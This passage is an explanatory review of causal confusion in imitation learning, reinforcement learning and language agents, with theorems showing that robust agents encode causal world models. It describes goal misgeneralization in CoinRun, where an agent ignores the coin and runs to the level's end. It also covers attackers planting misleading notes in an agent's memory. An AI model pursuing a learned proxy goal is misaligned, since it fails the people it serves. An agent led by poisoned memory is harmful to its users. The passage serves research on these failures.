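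Trial episodes are dangerous with a real car, because some candidate policies will crash it. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, instead have experimenters set the system's starting state at random, so that no earlier action of the expert can have influenced it. Their method then selects which inputs to hide, without expert queries, rewards or a causal graph. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it never hides an input that influences the expert, and they demonstrate the method on two simple control systems.

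### What the expert knew

Hiding inputs cannot help when the confounder is missing from the data. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of airline tickets. Fares and sales both rise during holidays, so a program trained on sales records that omit the dates may infer that higher fares increase sales.

One solution is to use an instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only by changing the action. Fuel costs can serve as one if they change fares but not people's wish to travel. Suppose that when fuel becomes more expensive, the average fare rises by $20 and the airline sells ten fewer seats per flight. Each extra dollar then reduces sales by half a seat per flight, regardless of how fares and sales are correlated in the holiday records.

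Sometimes no such variable exists, but an imitator may still be able to match an expert who knew more than the records show. For example, a pricing manager might raise fares because of a football final that the database doesn't mention. The imitator could infer the event from strong sales on earlier days, so Shao recommends policies that use history. But history made copying easier in the driving results, so the imitator has to use past observations to infer what the expert knew without also learning misleading correlations from them.

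### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

An imitator that has learned the correct probabilities can still go wrong by updating on its own choices. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices and their results, but not on what the expert was told, correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model chooses a box itself, it can then wrongly treat its own choice as evidence that the prize is there.

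Now the model has to choose. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it treats this choice as it treated the expert's, it becomes certain that the box contains the prize. The true probability is 1/2. The prize's location θ is a confounder, because it influenced both the expert's action a and the result o. The model's own action is an intervention, which cuts the arrow from θ to a. The two ways of updating differ by one factor:

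P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), so the model learns from the result of its action but not from having chosen it.

The mistake can reinforce itself when an agent makes repeated choices. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, a gambling machine has five arms, the best of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, pulling each of the others 10% of the time. The table shows an imitator's belief that arm 3 is best if it pulls arm 3 and wins nothing.

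| | Own action treated as evidence | Own action treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 20% | 20% |
| After choosing arm 3 | 60% | 20% |
| After winning nothing | 33% | 8% |

In the first column, the imitator is more confident in the arm after losing. A second loss on the same arm would raise the probability to 50%. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method. The imitator that treated its actions as evidence settled on a wrong arm in two runs, while the one that treated them as interventions was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three.

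Language models face the same problem because their own words become part of the text from which they predict the next word. In an imagined conversation, a restaurant's ordering system says that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a correction that the menu has tacos instead, and then returns to cheeseburgers. The system treats its earlier statement as evidence about the menu, as if a well-informed employee had written it. Ortega and colleagues did not test language models, but they expect the effect to be small when the conversation reveals most of what the writer of such a text would have known, and large when it doesn't.

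In their proposed training method, the model acts, and the expert then says what the ideal action would have been at that point. The model's loss depends on the probability it gave to the expert's action, but its own action goes into the history. The expert must therefore be available during training. A fixed set of recordings isn't enough in general, even if it contains every possible sequence of events, because another recording that begins with the model's action may come from a case with a different hidden θ. The imitators in Lampinen and colleagues' study avoided this difficulty because their expert began each episode without hidden knowledge and had to experiment too.

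### The paddle and the coin

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards. Standard methods do not treat the agent's actions as evidence about hidden variables, so they avoid the mistake in the prize example. They can still produce an agent that relies on the wrong cue.

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, report a previously unknown problem in which agents trained on the game learn to use the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, explain that the computer opponent follows the ball, so its paddle is almost always at the ball's height. One agent that achieved the maximum score in normal play moved the wrong way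 and missed the ball once the opponent was invisible. Performance also drops if the opponent stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent. People have no trouble with either change.

The agent experiments constantly during training, but only with its own paddle. It can't move the opponent's paddle away from the ball, so its experiments never break the correlation between the two. An explanation map, which highlights the parts of the screen that influence the agent's choice, didn't expose the problem either. It made the agent appear to understand where to return the ball.

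An agent trained on the game CoinRun failed in a different way. In the game, described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a character starts at the left of each level, avoids obstacles and earns a reward only by collecting a coin at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) moved the coin to random places after training, and the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

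Success rates can hide this behaviour. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels still got the randomly placed coin in 59.1% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5%, so the trained agent probably got most of its coins because they lay on its route. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles.

### A wrong belief or a wrong goal?

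The CoinRun agent might be looking for the coin in the wrong place, or it might be trying to reach the end of the level. A single choice is consistent with both explanations, because an agent that maximises expected value acts on probabilities multiplied by values. If it prefers the end of the level to the middle by a factor of nine, it may consider the coin nine times as likely to be at the end, or it may care nine times as much about what happens there.

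We can tell these explanations apart by observing how the agent behaves after it receives information that should change its belief but not its goal. Suppose an agent with a memory plays several levels in a row, with its weights fixed, and never finds the coin at the end. It should start searching elsewhere if it wants the coin, but carry on as before if it wants to reach the end. This test doesn't work for a network with fixed weights and no memory, because such a network can't revise its beliefs from one level to the next.

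The agent in *CoinRun* ran past a visible coin, which is some evidence that it had learned the wrong goal. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the coin was always next to the wall at the end of the level during training, so the agent never had to learn to recognise the coin itself.

The way an agent fails can also help show whether it has a wrong belief or a wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* separates cases in which the agent dies or gets stuck from those in which it misses the coin but reaches the end. In the second kind, the agent is still skilled at something, which fits a wrong goal. The Pong agent with an invisible opponent misses the ball, which fits a wrong belief about where the ball is. Some systems also output predictions, which can settle the question. The imitator in the prize example predicts a prize with certainty, so its error is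 a wrong belief. The distinction matters because better information can correct a wrong belief while the system is running but would not correct a wrong goal.

### Remedies for games and robots

More varied training is enough to fix the problem in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of each training level produced an agent that collected them throughout the level. To use this remedy, a designer must already suspect that the coin's position is the problem.

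Models built around objects can help people find such problems. The agents designed by Delfosse and colleagues pass information through layers of readable concepts, including relations between objects, so an expert can inspect and revise them. The researchers discovered and corrected the Pong problem this way. However, Dillies and colleagues note that agents given objects instead of pixels also relied on the opponent's paddle, so representing objects separately is not enough.

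The researchers' own tool, COMET, recovers a game's rules from about 8,000 recorded steps of play. It matches the objects on screen to values in the game's memory, then searches for simple equations that predict how those values change, such as "the new height equals the old height plus the vertical speed". In Pong it correctly found the ball's horizontal and vertical speeds. But it also produced an equation in which the ball's vertical speed sets the opponent's speed, because that equation was simpler than the true rule and nearly always correct. So COMET reproduced the misleading correlation it was designed to remove. The researchers suggest testing the equation by changing the ball's speed in memory. COMET needs access to a simulator's internal state, and they have not yet shown that agents using its models play better.

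Another approach uses the expert's gaze. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked during 1,160 minutes of play across 15 Atari games. They trained networks to predict the player's action, with a penalty when the network's strongest internal activity was far from where the player had looked. The eye tracker is needed only during training. Compared with plain cloning, scores rose by an average of 13.0% in the normal games and 27.1% in versions that displayed the previous action on the screen. In a driving simulator, the gain was about 8% on both familiar and new routes.

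In 11 of the 15 games, the gaze-trained agents that saw the previous action still scored lower than plain cloning agents that didn't see it, so the larger gain doesn't show that gaze removed the confusion. When someone knows which feature is misleading, removing it usually works better than training with gaze. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that their method isn't designed for the copycat problem, in which the misleading information comes from earlier frames rather than from a particular part of the image.

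In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion in Observations*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied de Haan and colleagues' method to a simulated two-armed robot. One arm had to pick up a red cube and pass it to the other. Six irrelevant cubes lay in fixed positions during training, and the researchers removed them for the test. The success rate of ACT, a standard imitation method, fell from 89% to 23%. The new version, Causal-ACT, randomly masks image features during training and then uses trial episodes to choose which to keep.

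| Training method | Success without the extra cubes |
|---|---|
| ACT | 23% |
| ACT, always six extra cubes but with varied colours and positions | 34% |
| ACT, one to six extra cubes with varied colours and positions | 91% |
| Causal-ACT, all features kept | 2% |
| Causal-ACT, a random set of features kept | 48% |
| Causal-ACT, features chosen by trial episodes | 82% |

Choosing features at random still gives about two-fifths of Causal-ACT's gain over ACT, so part of the benefit comes from training with masks rather than from finding the causes. The selected features add the rest, but choosing them required rewards from trial episodes, which ordinary ACT doesn't use. Varying the number of cubes worked best, but it required new demonstrations and some idea of what might change, while Causal-ACT used the original recordings.

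The two studies also disagree about whether each input must represent a separate part of the scene. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the inputs of one control task together, their method earned lower rewards. Chen and colleagues prove that the expert's rule can be identified from the true causes even if the inputs affect one another. The proof doesn't guarantee that a network's features separate the red cube from the distractors. If one feature mixes them, no mask can keep the cube and remove the distractors. Chen and colleagues' evidence that this problem is manageable comes from one simulated task.

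### Misleading memories in language agents

Language-model agents can keep notes on past tasks and retrieve them later. *The Trap of Trajectory* (May 2026) examines how these notes spread misleading correlations. Suppose an agent has to heat some food. The heating task causes it to retrieve notes that mention a microwave, and also makes going to the microwave the right action. The agent may learn to go to the microwave whenever a note mentions one, even if the task doesn't involve heating. Its actions then produce more notes with the same association.

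The researchers built tests from four existing datasets, covering household tasks, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. They looked for three sources of misleading correlation: a recorded confounder, an unrecorded confounder and a collider. A collider can arise when an agent saves only successful attempts, because unrelated features that both contribute to success become correlated in the saved notes. The table gives results for the household tasks with AriGraph, a memory system that stores notes as a network of linked items. The last three columns show how often agents relied on each kind of misleading correlation.

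| Agent | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Recorded confounder | Unrecorded confounder | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, no memory | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3.6 with AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 45.8% |
| Llama 4 with AriGraph | 71.6% | 46.2% | 61.8% | 38.7% |
| Llama 4 with AriGraph and CAMEL | 83.2% | 27.2% | 42.5% | 20.3% |

Memory made Qwen3.6 much more accurate on ordinary tasks and much more likely to follow misleading patterns. Some of the increase in following misleading patterns is unavoidable, because an agent without a memory has no misleading notes to follow. The study's labels depend on a causal graph that the researchers built from the order of events and the recorded context. If that graph omits a real effect, the method may classify that effect as an unrecorded confounder.

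CAMEL, the proposed remedy, changes the numerical representations used to find relevant notes. Notes written at the same step share a context, such as the room the agent was in, so CAMEL subtracts their average representation, which leaves what is specific to each note. Whether it saves a note depends on how much the note differs from existing ones, not on whether the attempt succeeded. When retrieving notes, it lowers the rank of those whose relevance depends heavily on features that vary mainly between steps. Subtracting the shared context could remove useful information, since the room sometimes does determine the right action, but accuracy on ordinary tasks rose in this test.

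CAMEL needs no retraining and no extra calls to the language model. In tests where attackers who knew how CAMEL worked planted misleading notes in the agent's memory, accuracy fell but stayed above that of an agent with no memory. For graph-based memories, the most damaging attacks used the links between notes, which CAMEL does not change, to imitate genuine causal chains.

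## What an agent must know to act well after a shift

More varied training corrected the CoinRun agent and the two-armed robot without a causal graph. This raises the question of whether enough variety, or a well-chosen architecture, could prepare an agent for any change without the agent learning what causes what. Transportability theory doesn't rule out that possibility, because it covers only assumptions that can be expressed in a causal diagram, and neural networks have many other inductive biases that might be enough. Richens and Everitt therefore ask what an agent must have learned if it copes with many shifts, whatever its design or training.

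The idea that good control requires a model goes back at least to 1970, when Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem shows much less than its title claims. It establishes only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, and a regulator that does the same thing in every state would meet that condition.

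### From good decisions to a causal model

In Richens and Everitt's setting, an agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility. The environment has finitely many variables, including every common cause, though the agent may observe only a few of them. Shifts are local interventions, which change a variable's value by a rule that ignores the other variables. Examples are setting a variable to 3, adding 2 to the value it would have had, and swapping yes and no. A shift can also be a mixture, which applies each of several local interventions with a known probability. The agent knows which mixture is in force when it decides.

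"Robust agents learn causal world models" makes two assumptions about the task. The first is that the decision does not affect any part of the environment that matters for the utility, and the second is that no single policy is best for every distribution. Without the second assumption, an agent could do well under every distribution while knowing nothing about its environment.

Their first theorem shows that if an agent acts optimally under every mixture of local interventions, then for almost all environments its policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect the utility, directly or indirectly. These include symptoms, which may affect the utility only by informing the decision. If the agent instead has a regret of at most δ under every mixture, its policies determine an approximate causal model, with errors that grow in proportion to δ when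 δ is small. Conversely, their final theorem shows that anyone with an approximately correct causal model can find a low-regret policy after any soft intervention, for any utility that depends on the model's variables.

As in the causal hierarchy theorem, exceptions have zero probability and require fine tuning. For example, if one variable changes only the spread of another, and the best decision depends only on the second variable's average, the agent can ignore the first variable.

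### Reading a probability from a decision

The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for correctly guessing whether Y is 0 or 1, and nothing otherwise. After do(X = 1), Y is 1 with probability 0.7, so the agent guesses 1. From this guess, an observer can infer only that the probability is at least one half. To find its value, the observer mixes in do(Y = 0) with probability q, which lowers the probability that Y is 1 to 0.7(1 − q).

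| q | Probability that Y is 1 | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 2/7 (about 0.29) | 0.50 | Either |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0 |

The observer doesn't need to know the middle column. The two guesses are equally good only when the probability is one half, so the flip point gives

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 / (1 − q).

With q = 2/7, this returns 0.7.

The observer then repeats the procedure with do(X = 0). Suppose Y is now 1 with probability 0.1. The agent starts by guessing 0, so the observer mixes in do(Y = 1) instead. The guess flips at q = 4/9, from which the observer works out that Y is 0 with probability 0.9 under do(X = 0). Setting X to different values therefore changes the probability of Y, so X causes Y. A common cause couldn't produce this difference under an intervention.

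The same guesses also reveal what causes X, although the agent never has to guess X. Suppose a third variable, Z, affects Y only through X, and the flip point after do(Z = 1) shows that Y is 1 with probability 0.58. From the earlier results,

P(Y = 1) = 0.1 + 0.6 · P(X = 1),

so X must be 1 with probability 0.8. Doing the same for do(Z = 0) shows whether Z affects X. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* describes the argument as an induction that starts with the causes of the utility, moves on to their causes, and continues until it has covered everything upstream.

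Methods for discovering causes usually measure how an intervention changes many variables, whereas this one measures only how it changes the decision. Richens and Everitt illustrate the method with a doctor who prescribes pain relief to patients who may have either of two diseases. No test detects either disease, but each has a treatment. An observer who saw how the doctor's prescribing changed after each treatment could work out how common the diseases are and whether one causes the other.

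### Agents with some regret

An agent with some regret may switch guesses too early or too late. In the guessing game, an agent with regret of at most δ can choose either guess when the two expected scores differ by no more than δ. The observer's estimate then lies between 0.7/(1 + δ) and 0.7/(1 − δ), which is 0.67 to 0.74 for δ = 0.05. If X changed the probability of Y only from 0.70 to 0.72, the observer could miss the effect. Richens and Everitt's method adds an arrow only when errors of this size can't explain the difference, so it may leave out weak causes but doesn't add false ones.

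Richens and Everitt tested a simple version of their method on 1,000 random environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. The method used the utility function and the agent's decisions after each intervention to estimate the probabilities and which variable caused the other. They expressed the agent's regret as a share of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift. With regret limited to 30%, the method still identified the causal direction correctly in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing.

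The researchers calculated these agents' decisions from the true causal model instead of training the agents on data. Each agent took the best decision, except that it chose at random between the two decisions whenever the worse one was within the regret limit. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can extract a causal model from a good enough policy, but it provides no evidence about whether trained networks have such policies.

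### How much the theorems cover

Knowing the shift makes the agent's task easier. An agent that achieves low regret without this information could also do so when given it, by ignoring it, so the theorems apply to that agent too. But such agents must be rare. In the guessing game, for example, an agent with no information about the shift can't tell whether someone has set Y to 0. Low regret therefore usually requires either a description of the shift or data from the new environment.

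Low regret is also a different standard from the one the invariance methods aim for. In the three-variable chain, the predictor that used only the cause was minimax, but before any shift it had a regret of 0.5 relative to the predictor that used both features. If the effect became an exact copy of the outcome, that regret would rise to 1. A predictor can therefore be minimax without meeting the theorems' condition, and the theorems do not imply that such a predictor contains a full causal model.

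The result also assumes a range of shifts that includes interventions on every variable that affects the utility, even those that nobody observes, and few real agents face anything like this. Suppose that only the share of people in dusty work ever changed at the lung clinic. A model that used both dust and smoking would stay accurate without representing whether cancer causes weight loss, or whether dusty work leads people to smoke. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles fewer shifts to have learned part of the causal model, but they don't work out which part. Their result is compatible with the benchmarks in which models with all features beat models with only causal ones, since each of those tasks involved one particular shift.

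The theorems concern decisions that do not affect the uncertain outcome, just as carrying an umbrella does not affect whether it rains. Within one environment, an agent can therefore make these decisions well with only an accurate predictor. The theorems show that such a predictor is not enough when the agent must choose well after every local intervention.

Richens and Everitt write that a robust agent "must have learned" a causal model. They mean that anyone with the agent's policy, the list of variables and the utility function can calculate the causal model. The agent need not store a graph or consult one when it decides. A table that listed the best guess for every mixture would satisfy the theorem, as would a network that reasoned about causes.

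The theorem is informative, although one might object that its premise already contains its conclusion, since an agent that acts well after every intervention must have the answers to many questions about interventions. Richens and Everitt reply that a policy contains only the best action in each case, which depends on the expected value of a single variable. It is not obvious that this should determine how hidden variables affect one another. Their reply does not make the premise any easier to meet, however.

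Finding out whether a network stores and uses a model requires looking inside it. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 experiment by Kenneth Li and others on a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The experimenters found a representation of the board in the network's internal activity. When they altered it, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board, even for positions outside the training distribution. This is direct evidence that the network used the representation, which analysing its policy alone could not provide.

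The theorems also describe an agent that already performs well, without implying that training will produce one. Suppose a learner has features and labels from one environment and must perform well after interventions on either. It needs to know whether the labels cause the features, but the data usually don't determine this. Unlabelled cases from new environments could help, because an intervention on the labels changes the distribution of features only if the labels cause them. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside an ordinary transfer problem. Limits on what can be learned about causes from data, such as those established by the causal hierarchy theorem, therefore also limit which robust agents training can produce.

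### Agents that pursue many goals

Some agents face a stable environment but receive many different goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that such agents must have an internal model if they can achieve a wide enough range of long goals. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that they could do without one, because the world is its own best model.

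The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent observes fully. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the agent can eventually reach any state from any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either complete a series of repair steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent's failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable probability.

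Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can use the agent's policy to calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The table applies this formula to a transition with a probability of 0.7.

| Maximum number of sub-goals | Success rate, relative to the best possible agent | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
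| 11 | 100% | 0.20 |
| 101 | 100% | 0.06 |
| 101 | 50% | 0.09 |
| 1,001 | 10% | 0.06 |

An agent that usually fails can therefore still contain an accurate model, if it sometimes achieves very long goals when the best agent would. For near-optimal agents, the error shrinks faster than the formula suggests, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. The bound is much less informative about rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.01 and the agent is optimal for goals with up to 101 sub-goals, the bound on the error is 0.014, which is larger than the probability.

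The recovery algorithm gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. Suppose the agent has to take action a in state s 100 times. One goal is met if at most k of these attempts lead to s′, the other if more than k do, and the agent's first move commits it to one of them. If the true probability is 0.7, "more than k" is the better choice for every k up to 69, and "at most k" is better from 70 onwards. The switch at 70 out of 100 gives the estimate of 0.7. Longer goals reveal more about the probability, because an estimate from ten attempts would be much coarser.

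The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only the next state. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. It would choose the first of two actions whether their success rates were 60% and 50% or 90% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy of this kind may put no limits on the individual transition probabilities. The agent in the guessing game also made only one decision, but there the observer could compare the unknown probability with a known one, q. In a stable environment, repeated attempts serve the same purpose as q.

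Richens and colleagues tested the recovery method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more capable agents. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agents could handle. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the method to work, although the test environment was very small.

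Richens and colleagues conclude that any training method that produces an agent able to generalise to long tasks must also produce a world model. Lange and Kording observe that reinforcement learning can produce adaptive behaviour without an explicit model, and that many organisms thrive in their niches with little ability to form one. These positions are compatible because an animal in a narrow niche may pursue only a few goals, and an agent without an explicit model may still have a policy from which an observer could calculate one. Like the earlier theorems, the result from Richens and colleagues shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. Their result also applies only to fully observed environments.

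An agent needs less causal knowledge to cope with new goals than to cope with new environments. Suppose a boiler's temperature and pressure change together within each time step. To plan, an agent needs the probability of each combination of temperature and pressure after each action. These probabilities can be the same whether temperature affects pressure or pressure affects temperature. If an engineer then fits a valve that holds the pressure constant, the agent must know which variable affects the other to predict the temperature. The probabilities used for planning still contain some causal knowledge, since they describe the effects of the agent's own actions. Richens and colleagues leave open how much causal knowledge an agent needs if it faces only new goals.

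### Decisions that change the environment

The first theorems applied only to decisions that don't affect the environment, which excluded most of the decisions for which people want causal knowledge, such as choosing a treatment. Richens and Everitt made this restriction mainly to simplify their proofs and expected that they could remove it. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove that an agent that adapts to shifts must have learned the causal model even when its actions affect the environment.

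*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, an earlier workshop paper by the same authors, uses the example of a program that controls a garden sprinkler. The program knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. Rain and the sprinkler both wet the grass, and the program gains reward when the grass is wet but loses some when it uses the sprinkler. The paper's algorithm can work out unknown parts of a causal graph like this one by observing the best policy after each shift.

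The workshop version assumes optimal policies and a known utility function. The user must also supply the variables that the decision directly affects, what else causes them, and the mechanisms that generate them. In the garden, the user would have to state how rain and the sprinkler wet the grass, and the algorithm could then recover how the month affects rain. A hospital could not use this version to learn a drug's direct effect from a doctor's policy, because it would have to supply that effect itself.

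The number of queries the algorithm needs also grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 20 yes-or-no variables there are about a million combinations of values, and finding each flip point takes many queries. Ceriscioli and Mohan extend the method to several agents in one environment. An observer who has recovered the causal model from one robust agent can calculate the best policies for the others, even if they have different goals.

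They also apply it to sequences of decisions in which the agent sees only part of the state. This works only if the mechanisms stay the same over time or the observer allows for the changes. In their example, an observer who studied a farm's irrigation system on two rainy days would conclude that irrigation doesn't affect soil moisture, because the rain had already soaked the ground.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continues this research and deals with robust decisions under uncertainty. In an AIhub interview, *Causal models for decision systems* (2026), Ceriscioli said that researchers do not yet have a scalable algorithm for extracting causal models from agents, and that the existing one mainly serves a theoretical purpose. He also described newer work on agents that don't know which shift has occurred. Such an agent holds beliefs about the current state and about which interventions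 may have changed its environment, and updates both as it acts. A robot built this way would start working out what had changed as soon as it was deployed. Ceriscioli expects this approach to lead to a practical extraction method.
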